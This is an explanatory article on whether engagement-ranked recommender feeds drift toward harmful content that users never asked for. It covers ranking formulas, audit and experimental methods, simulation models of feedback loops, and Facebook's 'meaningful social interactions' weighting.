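# Whether Recommender Systems Drift Toward Harmful Content Without User Requests

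## How feeds are ranked and what counts as an unrequested change

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees on an online service. On TikTok, YouTube, Facebook, X and LinkedIn, it fills the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos on the app's main screen. Most large feeds first show the items the system predicts will draw the most engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as watch time, likes, comments and shares. Researchers, journalists and regulators have asked for years whether such feeds drift, meaning that the share of harmful material in a person's feed gradually grows even though the person never searched for, followed or liked it. This material ranges from false claims about vaccines to videos about self-harm.

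Published studies disagree partly because platforms differ and change their systems, and partly because the studies use the same words for different things. For example, an account that likes every flat-earth video it is shown tests something different from an account that scrolls past everything, but both kinds of test have led to headlines about what "the algorithm" does.

### The steps of a modern feed

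*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and industry veterans, divides the process of building a feed into four stages. First, the platform removes items that break its rules. It then gathers candidates, a small set of items that the user might want. According to Google's teaching material on recommender systems, YouTube's candidate stage cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. Next, the ranking stage gives each candidate a score. Finally, the re-ranking stage adjusts the order, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen.

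*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a working feed. The system collects candidate posts from several sources, and a ranking model predicts how likely the member is to take each of several actions on each post. These actions include "long dwell" (staying on a post beyond a set time) and "contribution" (a like, comment or share). The system combines the predictions into one weighted score, and business rules then modify the sorted list. *MultiSlot ReRanker* (2024) describes a re-ranking method, using the LinkedIn feed as its example. A second model estimates the chance of a click, like, comment, share or skip for each position in turn, taking into account how many videos, adverts or job notices are already above it.

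LinkedIn trains its ranking model on past impressions (an impression is one post that appeared on one member's screen) and updates it daily with the newest behaviour. This creates a feedback loop in which recommendations shape what people do, and what they do trains later recommendations. The training data covers only behaviour inside the feed, because people can't react to posts they were never shown. Platforms weaken this feedback loop a little through exploration, which means showing people items outside their known interests to learn how they respond. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan singles out TikTok for its emphasis on exploration. Exploration puts some unrequested items in a feed by design, and most of them are presumably harmless.

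### The score

The ranking stage usually rests on a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i, c)

Here u is the person, i is the item, and c is the context, such as the time of day or the video the person has just watched. Each a is an action the platform counts, and P(a | u, i, c) is the estimated probability that the person will take that action if the item appears in that context. The weight wₐ sets how much the action counts toward the score, and it can be negative for an action such as reporting a post. Σ adds up the results for all the actions. Some platforms predict an amount instead of a probability. YouTube, for example, ranks by expected minutes watched, according to Narayanan. Facebook's 2018 formula and X's published ranking code are both variations on this sum.

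In a hypothetical feed that scores posts only on likes and comments, a like has weight 1 and a comment has weight 5. The model predicts a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment for a recipe, which therefore scores (0.10 × 1) + (0.01 × 5) = 0.15. It predicts a 4% chance of each for an argumentative post, which scores (0.04 × 1) + (0.04 × 5) = 0.24 and ranks first. If the weight of a comment is cut to 1, the recipe scores 0.11 and the argumentative post 0.08, so the recipe ranks first even though the predictions haven't changed.

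Public argument about feeds often confuses the ranking model with its objective. The ranking model learns from data to predict how likely a user is to take each action, and the objective defines which actions count and how much each is worth. In 2010 Facebook still ranked posts with a formula that engineers wrote by hand. Machine learning has since taken over the prediction step in nearly every large feed, so a typical feed is both "learned" and "engagement-optimised".

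In its latest upgrade, LinkedIn replaced its ranking model with a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies large language models. The new model still predicts the same kind of target, long dwell and contributions, but more accurately. In tests on live users, time spent on the feed rose by 2.10%, and likes, comments and reshares rose by 3.52%.

A platform could also do the reverse, keeping a learned model but changing what it predicts. Moehring and colleagues list predictions that have nothing to do with clicks, such as how a person would answer the question "Is this item worth your time?" A model that predicts survey answers is as much a learned model as one that predicts comments. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* compares ranking by engagement on Twitter with ranking by stated preference, which is what people say they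 want to see when asked. A chronological feed, which orders posts by time and predicts nothing, is another point of comparison. In some systems, the model and its target are harder to separate. Fixed rules assign a value to each past behaviour, and a neural network trained on those values produces the score directly. People still choose the weights, but the weights are then part of the training data, where outsiders will find them harder to see.

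Narayanan gives a practical reason for ranking by engagement. A company may want advertising revenue or contented users who come back next year, but the software can't use either goal to decide which video to show one person at a given moment. Engagement gives feedback on every item, so it serves as a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of what its designers or users want. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray et al., 2022) acknowledges the same limitation from the design side. Platforms choose engagement signals as indicators of value, but the signals don't match that value in every case. This gap makes drift toward harmful content possible, though it doesn't establish that drift occurs.

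### What the person has asked for

People rarely tell a feed in words what they want. Their actions signal it with varying clarity, and whether harmful content counts as unrequested depends on which signals came before it.

| What the person or test account does | What the behaviour indicates | Status of harmful items that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a new account and watches every item for the same time | No particular taste | Unrequested |
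| Shows interest in a related harmless subject, such as fitness | Interest in that subject | Unrequested where they concern something else, such as starvation diets |
| Lingers on a harmful video | Attention, for unknown reasons | Disputed |
| Likes a video | Usually approval | Requested, as to the subject |
| Searches for a subject | Stated interest in it | Requested as to the subject, not as to the harm |
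| Skips or rejects a subject after earlier interest | Withdrawal of the interest | Unrequested from then on |

Counting a search as a request needs the qualification in the table. Someone who searches for "depression help" has asked for videos about depression, but not for ones that make self-harm look normal. A researcher who counts every video on the subject as requested would miss the failure that matters most to that person.

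Watch time is hard to classify as a request, because people also linger on things that upset or puzzle them. Moehring and colleagues class watch time and dwell time as ambiguous signals from which a platform infers a preference, and a keyword search as a stated preference. TikTok's own guidance, as quoted by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, is that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". On that view, watching a video to the end is a choice, and the feed only responds to it. But Kaplan and colleagues also report that any amount of watch time acts as a signal, so nobody can use TikTok without sending ambiguous signals.

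Researchers also disagree on how long an account must stay on a video to count as lingering. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts "skipped" a video by leaving after 0.2 to 2 seconds. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026), the avoiding accounts watched each mental health video for about seven seconds, because the software needed that time to take screenshots and classify what it saw. Accounts that simulated interest stayed 25 seconds longer. Outsiders can't tell whether TikTok's system treats seven seconds as avoidance or as mild interest. It seems safest to give lingering its own grade, because experiments with lingering accounts measure how a feed responds to attention and provide little evidence about people who don't linger.

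Active avoidance is easier to interpret. Kaplan and colleagues gave TikTok accounts an interest in cooking, then had some keep watching cooking videos, some skip them, and some mark them "Not Interested." Cooking made up 30.5% of the next videos for accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped, and 4.75% for those that used the button. The last figure was not statistically different from that of accounts with no cooking history. When the team extended the test to fitness and sports betting, the button worked better than skipping in ten of fifteen runs and had no clear advantage in the other five. Avoiding a subject therefore reduces how often it appears, at least for these subjects and while the person keeps avoiding it. However, TikTok puts the button in the share menu or behind a long press, where many users may never find it.

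### Three claims and the baseline each one needs

The weakest claim is that harmful items appear at all. Supporting it requires a definition of harm, a count of harmful items and the total number of items shown, because three harmful videos in 30 is a much higher rate than three in 3,000. Attributing those items to personalisation also requires a comparison. In the TikTok experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, an account that skipped everything still received 17 cooking videos among its first 200, because cooking is common on TikTok, and three on sports betting. Accounts that had searched for either subject and watched 25 of the results got 89 videos on that subject.

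The baseline for measuring drift is the same account's earlier feed. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, define drift as a gradual change in the proportion of videos with a given characteristic. A sudden jump just after a search is ordinary personalisation, and a study that starts measuring before the search will mix that jump with drift. Control accounts running on the same days also matter, because an election or a disease outbreak changes what everybody posts. Pecher and colleagues add accounts interested in cooking, a neutral subject, to see how far the feed would follow any interest. They acknowledge that events in the United States may explain part of a shift they saw in political videos.

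Showing that the recommender caused the rise requires knowing what the same person would have watched otherwise, which nobody can observe directly. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) illustrates the problem with an Amazon shopper who is looking at winter gloves, notices a recommended hat and clicks on it. A simple count attributes the visit to the recommender, but the shopper may have already wanted a hat and would have searched for one anyway. Such counts attribute roughly 10 to 30% of site activity to recommenders, but the share that recommenders actually cause could be much smaller.

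"Otherwise" can also mean either without recommendations or with a feed ranked for a different objective. The first comparison tests the recommender as a whole, and the second tests the engagement objective. A feed ranked for engagement might lead people to more harmful videos than they would find by searching, but fewer than a chronological feed would show them. Blaming engagement in particular therefore requires comparing feeds with different objectives.

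### What each kind of study can show

Test accounts, also called sock puppets, are accounts that researchers run, by hand or with software, to record what a platform recommends. Researchers control everything the account does, so they can change one behaviour and hold the rest fixed. Kaplan and colleagues recorded an account's network traffic and replayed it from new accounts, which gave them copies with identical viewing histories. They also found a way to see the next 200 videos in the feed without reporting any viewing to TikTok, so measuring the feed didn't change it. Test accounts can show what the system recommends to an account that behaves in a certain way, but not how many people behave that way, which may be very few. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, note that accounts which blindly follow recommendations reach increasingly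 extreme or false content, while records of real users suggest that recommendations are not the main route to it. They argue, with support from a simulation, that this is because most people seldom choose such items when offered them.

Counterfactual bots are test accounts that start with a real person's viewing history. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) had four bots watch the same 60 videos from one person's record. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed fixed rules, such as always playing the top suggestion in the sidebar. The average political slant of the first bot's videos minus that of a rule-following bot's videos gives an estimate of what the person's own choices contributed. This comes much closer to a causal answer than an ordinary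 audit does, but the person's history was also shaped by YouTube's recommendations. The method therefore measures what the recommender adds from a given moment onward, and years of earlier influence on taste would show up as the person's own preference.

A panel study records what the same real people view over months. The panel behind the YouTube bots covered 87,988 people's desktop browsing over 15 months. Such records show whether people consume more harmful content over time and whether they arrive at it from other websites. As Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out, the records omit recommendations people ignored, so a feed could offer worse material than anyone's history shows. Averages can also hide small groups, and only 1.12% of the viewing histories in their sample fell into the far-right category.

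In a platform experiment, the company randomly assigns real users to different versions of the feed. *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to the dissemination of illegal and harmful content* (Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence, 2023), a report commissioned by the British regulator Ofcom, sorts evaluation methods into observation, experiment and self-report, and concludes that only experiments can show cause directly. These experiments are limited by who runs them and how long they last. LinkedIn's tests tracked time spent and interactions but not harm, so they could not show whether a change to the feed made it more harmful. Short tests also miss slow change, which is why Moehring and colleagues want platforms to exempt some users from design changes for 12 months or more and publish the results. Even a long test usually doesn't affect what creators post, whereas changing the ranking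 objective for all users would.

Surveys and diaries record what people say they saw and, unlike viewing logs, whether they wanted it. The Twitter audit in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement ranking selected, which watch times alone could not have revealed. But people forget, and they rarely know why an item reached them, so self-reports describe exposure without establishing its cause.

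### How researchers define and label harm

All of these methods need someone to decide which items are harmful. Pattrn uses the term for content that is "in some way damaging to the users who view it", which includes legal material such as misinformation. Platforms often count only views of items that break their own rules, a narrower measure that changes when the rules change. Jamie and colleagues label a mental health video "potentially harmful" if it could normalise harmful behaviour, spread misinformation or worsen distress. Their subtypes include "toxic positivity" alongside suicide and self-harm, so a headline figure based on their definition includes many videos that are relentlessly cheerful.

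Researchers now use language models to label most of the thousands of videos they collect, and check a sample by hand. The accuracy of these labels varies. Pecher and colleagues report 95 to 98% accuracy at recognising their polarising topics, but they found their test videos with queries as plain as "proof earth is flat", and videos in a real feed are less clear-cut. Jamie and colleagues compared their classifier's labels for 100 videos with those of one human annotator. The classifier scored 64.52% for potentially harmful content on F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged videos that were correctly flagged with the share of true cases the classifier caught.

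When harmful videos are rare, even a small error rate can badly distort a count of them. Suppose that 10 videos in 1,000 are harmful, and that a classifier catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It reports about 30, three times the true number. If the true number then doubles to 20, the classifier reports about 40. Both counts are about 20 too high, but the increase of 10 is nearly correct. Labelling errors therefore weaken claims about change less than claims about presence, provided the error rate stays the same. Jamie and colleagues rely on a constant error rate when they compare their accounts, but it may not have been perfectly constant. Only videos about mental health could be labelled harmful, so a feed with more of them also gave the classifier more chances to flag a harmless one.

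## How an engagement objective could produce drift: models, simulations and a field experiment

An engagement-ranked feed could fill with harmful material even if nobody at the company intended it and the viewer never asked for it. In principle, this could happen if harmful material attracted only slightly more attention than other material, as long as that advantage compounded.

### A toy example

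Suppose that 1% of the items in a feed are harmful, and that the person spends 20% longer on a harmful item than on any other. After each round, the system resets the mix in proportion to the attention each kind of item received. The odds of harmful to harmless items start at 1 to 99, and every round multiplies them by 1.2:

odds after n rounds = (1/99) × 1.2ⁿ

The harmful share of the feed grows slowly at first. It is about 6% after 10 rounds, 28% after 20 and 71% after 30. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic shows why a modest difference in watch time could matter so much.

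If the platform applies a 20% ranking penalty, multiplying the weight of every harmful item by 0.8, the growth factor becomes 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and after 30 rounds the share has fallen to about 0.3%. A penalty of one-sixth would keep the share constant. With a 15% penalty, the factor is 1.02, and the share rises so slowly that a short test could easily miss it.

The 71% figure also depends on generous assumptions: the person never gets bored, the system never explores, and the supply of harmful items never runs out. Relaxing these one at a time changes the result a great deal.

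| Change to the example | Harmful share after 30 rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Ranking penalty of 20% | 0.3% |
| Ranking penalty of 15% | 1.8% |
| Boredom: the 20% advantage halves every round | 1.4% |
| Exploration: a random tenth of each feed, 1% of it harmful | 15% |
| Limited supply: 100 harmful videos, 100 items a round, no repeats | 0%, because the videos run out after about 17 rounds |

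Harmful videos' share of the feed barely grows if the person quickly gets bored of them. Random exploration also limits that share here because it keeps bringing in ordinary items, although exploration can raise it when a system doesn't yet know what holds a person's attention. The limited supply of harmful videos matters most for narrow subjects, since the original run needs about 700 different ones that suit this one person.

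The 20% is also an assumption. If this person spent 20% less time on harmful items, the same objective would remove almost all of them. The rise is also gradual because the reweighting is gradual. A system that started with data on the extra attention and sorted by it would put every harmful item at the top in the first round, so the change would be too sudden to count as drift.

### When longer sessions leave people worse off

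The toy system treats attention as a measure of value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models what happens when that assumption is wrong. In the model, the platform's only goal is its users' welfare, but it can observe only how long they stay.

Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, but it can decide whether to leave only when the current item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The model defines the user's real preferences as those of the reflective self, which is as much a philosophical choice as a technical one.

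Four quantities determine the outcome. An item is worth v on average to the reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth W if spent on something else. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. An item triggers the impulse to continue with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness", after the way people eat potato chips. Expected session length T and expected welfare S are then:

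T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the items the user then watched on impulse, each of which lowers S by W and has no value to the user. If S would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

With v = 3, W = 1, q = 0.8 and no moreishness (p = 0), the user watches five videos on average and gains 10 units of welfare. If the platform finds videos that people want more of, raising q to 0.9, the average session doubles to ten videos and welfare doubles to 20. If it instead finds more compulsive videos, raising p to five-sixths, the average session also doubles to ten, but welfare halves to 5. A platform that relies on session length can't tell which change it has made.

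If the platform can vary only compulsiveness, maximising engagement pushes welfare to zero. In the example, this happens when p reaches ten-elevenths and the session averages 15 videos. Any further increase makes the app not worth opening, so the most engaged users abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds generally when only compulsiveness can vary, and they compare it to some heavy users going "cold turkey".

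They find that engagement is a good guide if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. When it fails, the content that maximises engagement must either be more moreish than the best content for users, or keep them interested for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. Moreishness can even help, up to a point, if the more compulsive videos are also more enjoyable.

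In the model, the content a user sees comes from a fixed distribution, so any drift would come from the platform's testing. If engineers try one change after another and keep whatever lengthens sessions, the feed can move towards compulsive content while each test looks like a success. Low welfare is broader than harmful content, though, since an endless supply of harmless pet videos could satisfy every condition for the bad outcome.

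### Feeds that change what people like

In both models so far, people's tastes stay fixed while the feed changes around them. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes change as well. In the simplest version of their model, a person's interest in an item, written μ, changes each time the item appears:

μ(next) = (1 + k) × μ(now) + b

Here k and b are constants. If k is 0.2 and b is zero, interest grows by a factor of 1.2 with each exposure, as in the toy example. If k is slightly negative, interest settles at a resting level however often the item appears. The direction of the result therefore depends on whether exposure strengthens or weakens people's interest, which can't be determined from the mathematics alone.

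Jiang and colleagues call a person's interests "degenerate" when they move without limit from where they started. They prove that this happens under mild conditions if the recommender keeps showing an item forever. The weaker form of the result requires only that interest above some level has some chance of rising and interest below it has some chance of falling. Even interest that wanders at random meets this condition and will eventually pass any limit. The stronger form, in which interest leaves and doesn't come back, requires each exposure to push it outwards on average. If people react that way, the recommender controls only how fast their interests degenerate, unless it stops showing the item.

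Their simulation compares how quickly five recommenders narrow a synthetic user's feed. The user sees 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The chance of a click depends on the user's current interest, and each click or failure to click changes that interest by a small fixed amount. The recommenders range from one that picks at random to one with perfect knowledge of how each item changes interest. All but the random one soon narrow the feed to the five items that reinforce interest most, and those that predict better generally do so faster.

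Adding a little random exploration to a recommender with accurate information about the user's current interests sped up degeneration, because it sometimes turned up an item that reinforced interest more strongly than the current favourites. Larger amounts slowed degeneration down again. A steady flow of new items also helped the recommenders that explored, since they no longer had to repeat the same items. It didn't prevent degeneration in the two recommenders with perfect knowledge, which kept recommending the same kind of item.

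According to *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022), Kalimeris and colleagues (2021) learn a stable fixed point, where people's preferences no longer change in response to recommendations. Their solution covers only matrix factorisation, a method that represents each person and each item by a short list of numbers and combines them to predict interest. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* also objects that Jiang and colleagues treat users and items as independent of each other. Collaborative filtering, the family of methods that includes matrix factorisation, uses one person's behaviour to predict another's. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

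None of this requires the recommender to get more reward by changing people's tastes, but a system rewarded over a long horizon can do so. Suppose a person will watch cooking videos for 10 minutes a day indefinitely. The same person will watch angry political videos for only 6 minutes a day at first, but after ten days will acquire a taste for them and watch for 14. A system that maximises each day's viewing shows cooking every day and gets 1,000 minutes in 100 days. A system that maximises the 100-day total shows politics from the start and gets 60 + 1,260 = 1,320 minutes, because the later gain outweighs the loss in the first ten days. The same calculation would favour opera if opera were the acquired taste, so the incentive is to change people in whatever direction increases total viewing, which may or may not be harmful.

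In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the fastest recommender ignores what the user currently likes and picks the items that will change the user's interests fastest. This maximises both long-run clicks and degeneration.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll and colleagues, scores recommendations to simulated users against different versions of their preferences. A recommender trained without a penalty for shifting preferences scored 7.49 by the users' preferences at the time, but −0.08 by their initial preferences. The users had come to like recommendations that they would initially have found worthless. With the penalty, the recommender scored 5.28 by the preferences at the time and 6.21 by the initial ones. The penalty therefore lowered the score that a company would see in its engagement data by about 30%. A penalised recommender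 did about as well when trained on an estimated model of the users as on an exact one, which is encouraging because no company has an exact model.

Many deployed ranking models have a much shorter horizon. LinkedIn's, for example, predicts what a member will do with one post, so its objective doesn't directly reward changing the member's tastes. If a company keeps only the design changes that raise use over several months, it might still end up selecting for systems that change tastes, but this is a conjecture.

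### What synthetic users leave open

A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible and which design choices speed it up, but not that it operates on TikTok or YouTube, because the researchers decide how the simulated users react. Jiang and colleagues chose a rule under which interest in every item eventually drifts without limit, so their results describe how fast this happens and aren't evidence that it happens to people. Under the different rule used by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, users seldom choose extreme items and consumption stays moderate.

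The simulated steps also don't correspond to a fixed length of time, so five thousand of them could represent a fortnight of heavy scrolling or several years. The models contain no actual harmful claims, such as false ones about vaccines, and no moderators to remove them. They also leave out creators' tendency to make more of whatever did well last week, which could make real drift worse than simulated drift. Turning the toy example into a forecast would require measuring how much more attention harmful items get on a real platform, how quickly that advantage fades, and how the ranking responds to it. Two studies from 2026 get closer by keeping the real recommender.

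### Thirty rounds on YouTube

*User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak, 2026) reports a simulation in which artificial viewers used the live YouTube site. The researchers ran 18,000 test accounts, signed out but with cookies that preserved each account's history. Every account first watched about 100 videos for 30 seconds each. Harmful videos made up none, a quarter or half of this history, depending on the account. Each account then received recommendations and chose a video 30 times. Half the accounts used the homepage and half used Up-Next, the queue beside the video that is playing.

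The accounts chose videos by position, regardless of content, and were more likely to pick those nearer the top. A language model used each video's title and description to label it as harmless or as one of three kinds of harm: physical, sexual, or hate and harassment. Health misinformation was not a category.

Li and colleagues also tested two things a browser extension could do for a real user. Downranking moved the videos most likely to be harmful to the bottom of the list. Replacement swapped each harmful video for a random harmless one. In both cases, the researchers measured harm in YouTube's original list, before the extension altered it. Any improvement therefore had to come from YouTube responding to what the account had watched. The homepage results, in percentage points, were as follows (the replacement figures come from the reported gaps between the two methods):

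| Harmful share of the starting history | Change over 30 rounds, no intervention | With replacement | With downranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.5 | about +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 25% | +0.6 | about +0.3 | −0.9 |
| 50% | −1.7 | about −2.2 | −3.1 |

The first row looks like unrequested drift. Accounts with a clean history and no preference for harmful videos were shown more of them after 30 rounds. But the accounts with the worst history were shown fewer, which is not what a runaway loop would produce. The groups seem to have moved towards one another, perhaps because the artificial history gradually lost its influence on YouTube's recommendations and each account returned to a feed for a viewer of no particular taste. This is only one reading, but it fits the design, because accounts that choose by position don't give harmful videos the extra attention that drives drift in the toy example. The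 study doesn't show what would happen to people who do linger on such videos.

Without any intervention, 8.48% of final homepage recommendations were labelled harmful, compared with 0.93% in Up-Next. The classifier was correct on 93.9% of test videos, so false positives could in theory account for most of the homepage figure. The low Up-Next figure makes this less likely, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary videos would be very unlikely to flag under 1% of Up-Next videos. However, homepage videos may be harder to classify.

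Downranking worked in every homepage group and worked better than replacement, which is a little surprising because replacement removes the harmful videos altogether. Li and colleagues suggest that random substitutes confuse the recommender, while downranking leaves the account choosing among videos that already suit its history, but they didn't test that explanation separately. In Up-Next, neither method significantly altered the change between the first and last rounds, though both reduced cumulative exposure over all 30 rounds for most groups. Among accounts with a 25% harmful history, for example, the cumulative share fell from 1.06% to 0.94% with replacement and 0.80% with downranking.

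The effects were much smaller than the penalty in the toy example would suggest. An extension changes what one account watches and has no access to YouTube's ranking formula. Physically harmful content accounted for most of the overall reduction, but it declined even without intervention. Sexual and hateful material on the homepage rose without intervention. The researchers could not distinguish either method from doing nothing for any single kind of harm.

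### A sleep reminder that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment with real users as well as a real recommender. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, ran a campaign against late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers to go to bed. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. This boost stopped once a clip had appeared, so each user received at most one boosted clip.

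Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 users from the boosted group and a comparison group of 100,000 from the rest. During the campaign, 18.48% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.26% of the comparison group. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group, and total use was 2.18% higher. The gap in late-night use shrank but was still 3.6% eight weeks after the campaign, while the gap in total use had disappeared by the seventh week.

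Kleinberg and colleagues also considered reminders. In their model, a break inserted into a feed is dull content that makes the feed less moreish, so people should leave sooner. This campaign had the opposite effect, perhaps partly because a friendly message from a film star isn't dull.

Luo and colleagues favor forced exploration as the explanation. They argue that before the campaign, the recommender underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so it collected no evidence of the mistake. The boost showed these users a celebrity, and the recommender changed their feeds based on how they reacted. Jiang and colleagues saw the same effect in simulation, where a little noise helped the system find what held the user's interest.

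Random assignment provides strong evidence that the campaign raised use. Several results also fit the proposed cause. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. showed no effect. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the boosted ranking doesn't control, didn't change. The mix of recommended videos did change, and the change lasted after the boost ended. The largest gains were in categories that celebrity fans already tended to watch.

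This support is weaker than it first appears. If the system had learned that people wanted celebrities, celebrity videos should have gained the most. But their share of recommendations rose by 1.46% during the campaign (about 0.03 percentage points, from a base of 2.03%), while the share of gaming videos rose by 3.85% (about 0.15 points, from a base of 3.92%). It isn't obvious how such small changes would keep people up so much longer. Staying up later could also have changed the mix of recommendations. If people watch more games late at night than during the day, the mix would shift toward games even if the recommender had learned nothing about celebrities.

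Luo and colleagues also predicted that the feed would change most for people who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system had the most left to learn about them. The estimates peak in the middle groups, at 1.13% and 1.71%, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The data are too noisy to show whether the prediction held, which could have helped distinguish learning from other explanations.

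Scaled to the people the boost actually reached, the estimates imply that night use rose by about 93%. A clip of under 30 seconds can't fill that time by itself, so either the recommender adjusted within days or the clip made people more willing to stay. Users played a larger fraction of what the feed offered in almost every category, whether or not it was related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching within categories, but a general increase in willingness to watch would produce the same pattern, and they concede that they can't fully exclude it. A habit of staying up, once formed, could also last for weeks. Seeing the recommender's updates directly would have helped to settle the question, but the researchers couldn't.

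Forced exploration is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation of the result. Even if it is correct, it explains only how much people watched and which subjects they saw. The health category's share of recommendations rose by 0.45% in relative terms in the eight weeks after the campaign, or less than 0.01 percentage points of the feed. The data also don't distinguish sound medical advice from false claims.

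## Facebook's engagement formula and its own test accounts

Unlike Luo and colleagues, Facebook's staff measured harmful posts at least some of the time, and some of their findings became public in 2021. Lawyers for Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave Congress a large set of internal documents, which a group of news organisations then obtained. Most are notes that employees wrote for one another. Journalists published parts of them, often without sample sizes or effect sizes, so these excerpts are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

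### A formula for meaningful interactions

In 2017 people were commenting, liking and resharing less on Facebook, and writing fewer posts of their own. In response, Mosseri (2018), who ran Facebook's main feed, News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that it would give priority to posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site but get more out of it, citing research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with others. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found from memos and training videos that Facebook also made the change because staff feared people might eventually leave.

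The company called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and built the first version in little over a month. According to Metz's CNN report, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, it asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They cared more about who responded than about how, and many placed little value on having a post reshared. Facebook also ran experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, to estimate how much more people would post if they received more feedback. It therefore based the weights partly on what people valued and partly on what kept them posting.

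The table combines those weights with the later changes that Merrill and Oremus reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (The Washington Post, 2021).

| Response to a post | Early weight | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | – |
| Emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) | 5 | 4 in 2018 and 1.5 in 2020; then 0 for angry, 2 for love and sad |
| Reshare without added text | 5 | – |
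| Reply to an invitation | 5 (Hagey and Horwitz) | – |
| RSVP for an event | 15 (Metz) or 30 (Hagey and Horwitz) | – |
| Very short comment | 15 | 0 for a single character, from 2020 |
| Comment, message or reshare of at least five different words | 30 | – |

Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor based on how close the two people were. The factor was 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

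These points measured interactions that had already happened. To rank a post before people saw it, Facebook had to predict those interactions, using the kind of weighted sum described earlier. Suppose a feed counts only likes and comments. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while a news story about a local housing dispute has a 6% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. If a like and a comment are each worth 1 point, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 and the story scores 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09. If a comment is worth 15 points instead, the photo scores 0.20 + (15 × 0.01) = 0.35 and the story scores 0.06 + (15 × 0.03) = 0.51. The story ranks above the photo once a comment is worth more than 7 points. The probabilities and the 1-point comment weight are invented, but Facebook did give a very short comment 15 points.

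The closeness factors should have lowered the ranking of some of these stories. If only strangers interact on the housing story, its score drops to 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.15, and the photo stays ahead unless the chance of a comment on the story rises from 3% to about 7.4%. But friends argue about the news too, and their comments presumably received full points.

The change worked for a while by the company's main measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that comments were falling more slowly and daily use had mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites a 2019 research note that lists time spent looking at News Feed among the gains. The two accounts may cover different periods or count time differently. But when Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

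### Angry posts and angry reactions

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded division. A BuzzFeed list about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals struggled. He said "fad/junky science" also did well. BuzzFeed had lost traffic since the change, so it had its own reasons to object. But an internal Facebook analysis in November 2018 supported part of the complaint. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative. After checking 13 other popular publishers and sites, the author found that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This is a correlation, and an upsetting story could attract both clicks and negative comments.

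In April 2019 two Facebook researchers passed on complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The simulations left out this response from creators. It matters for any comparison between feeds because if parties write more attacks when ranking rewards them, even a chronological feed will contain more attacks.

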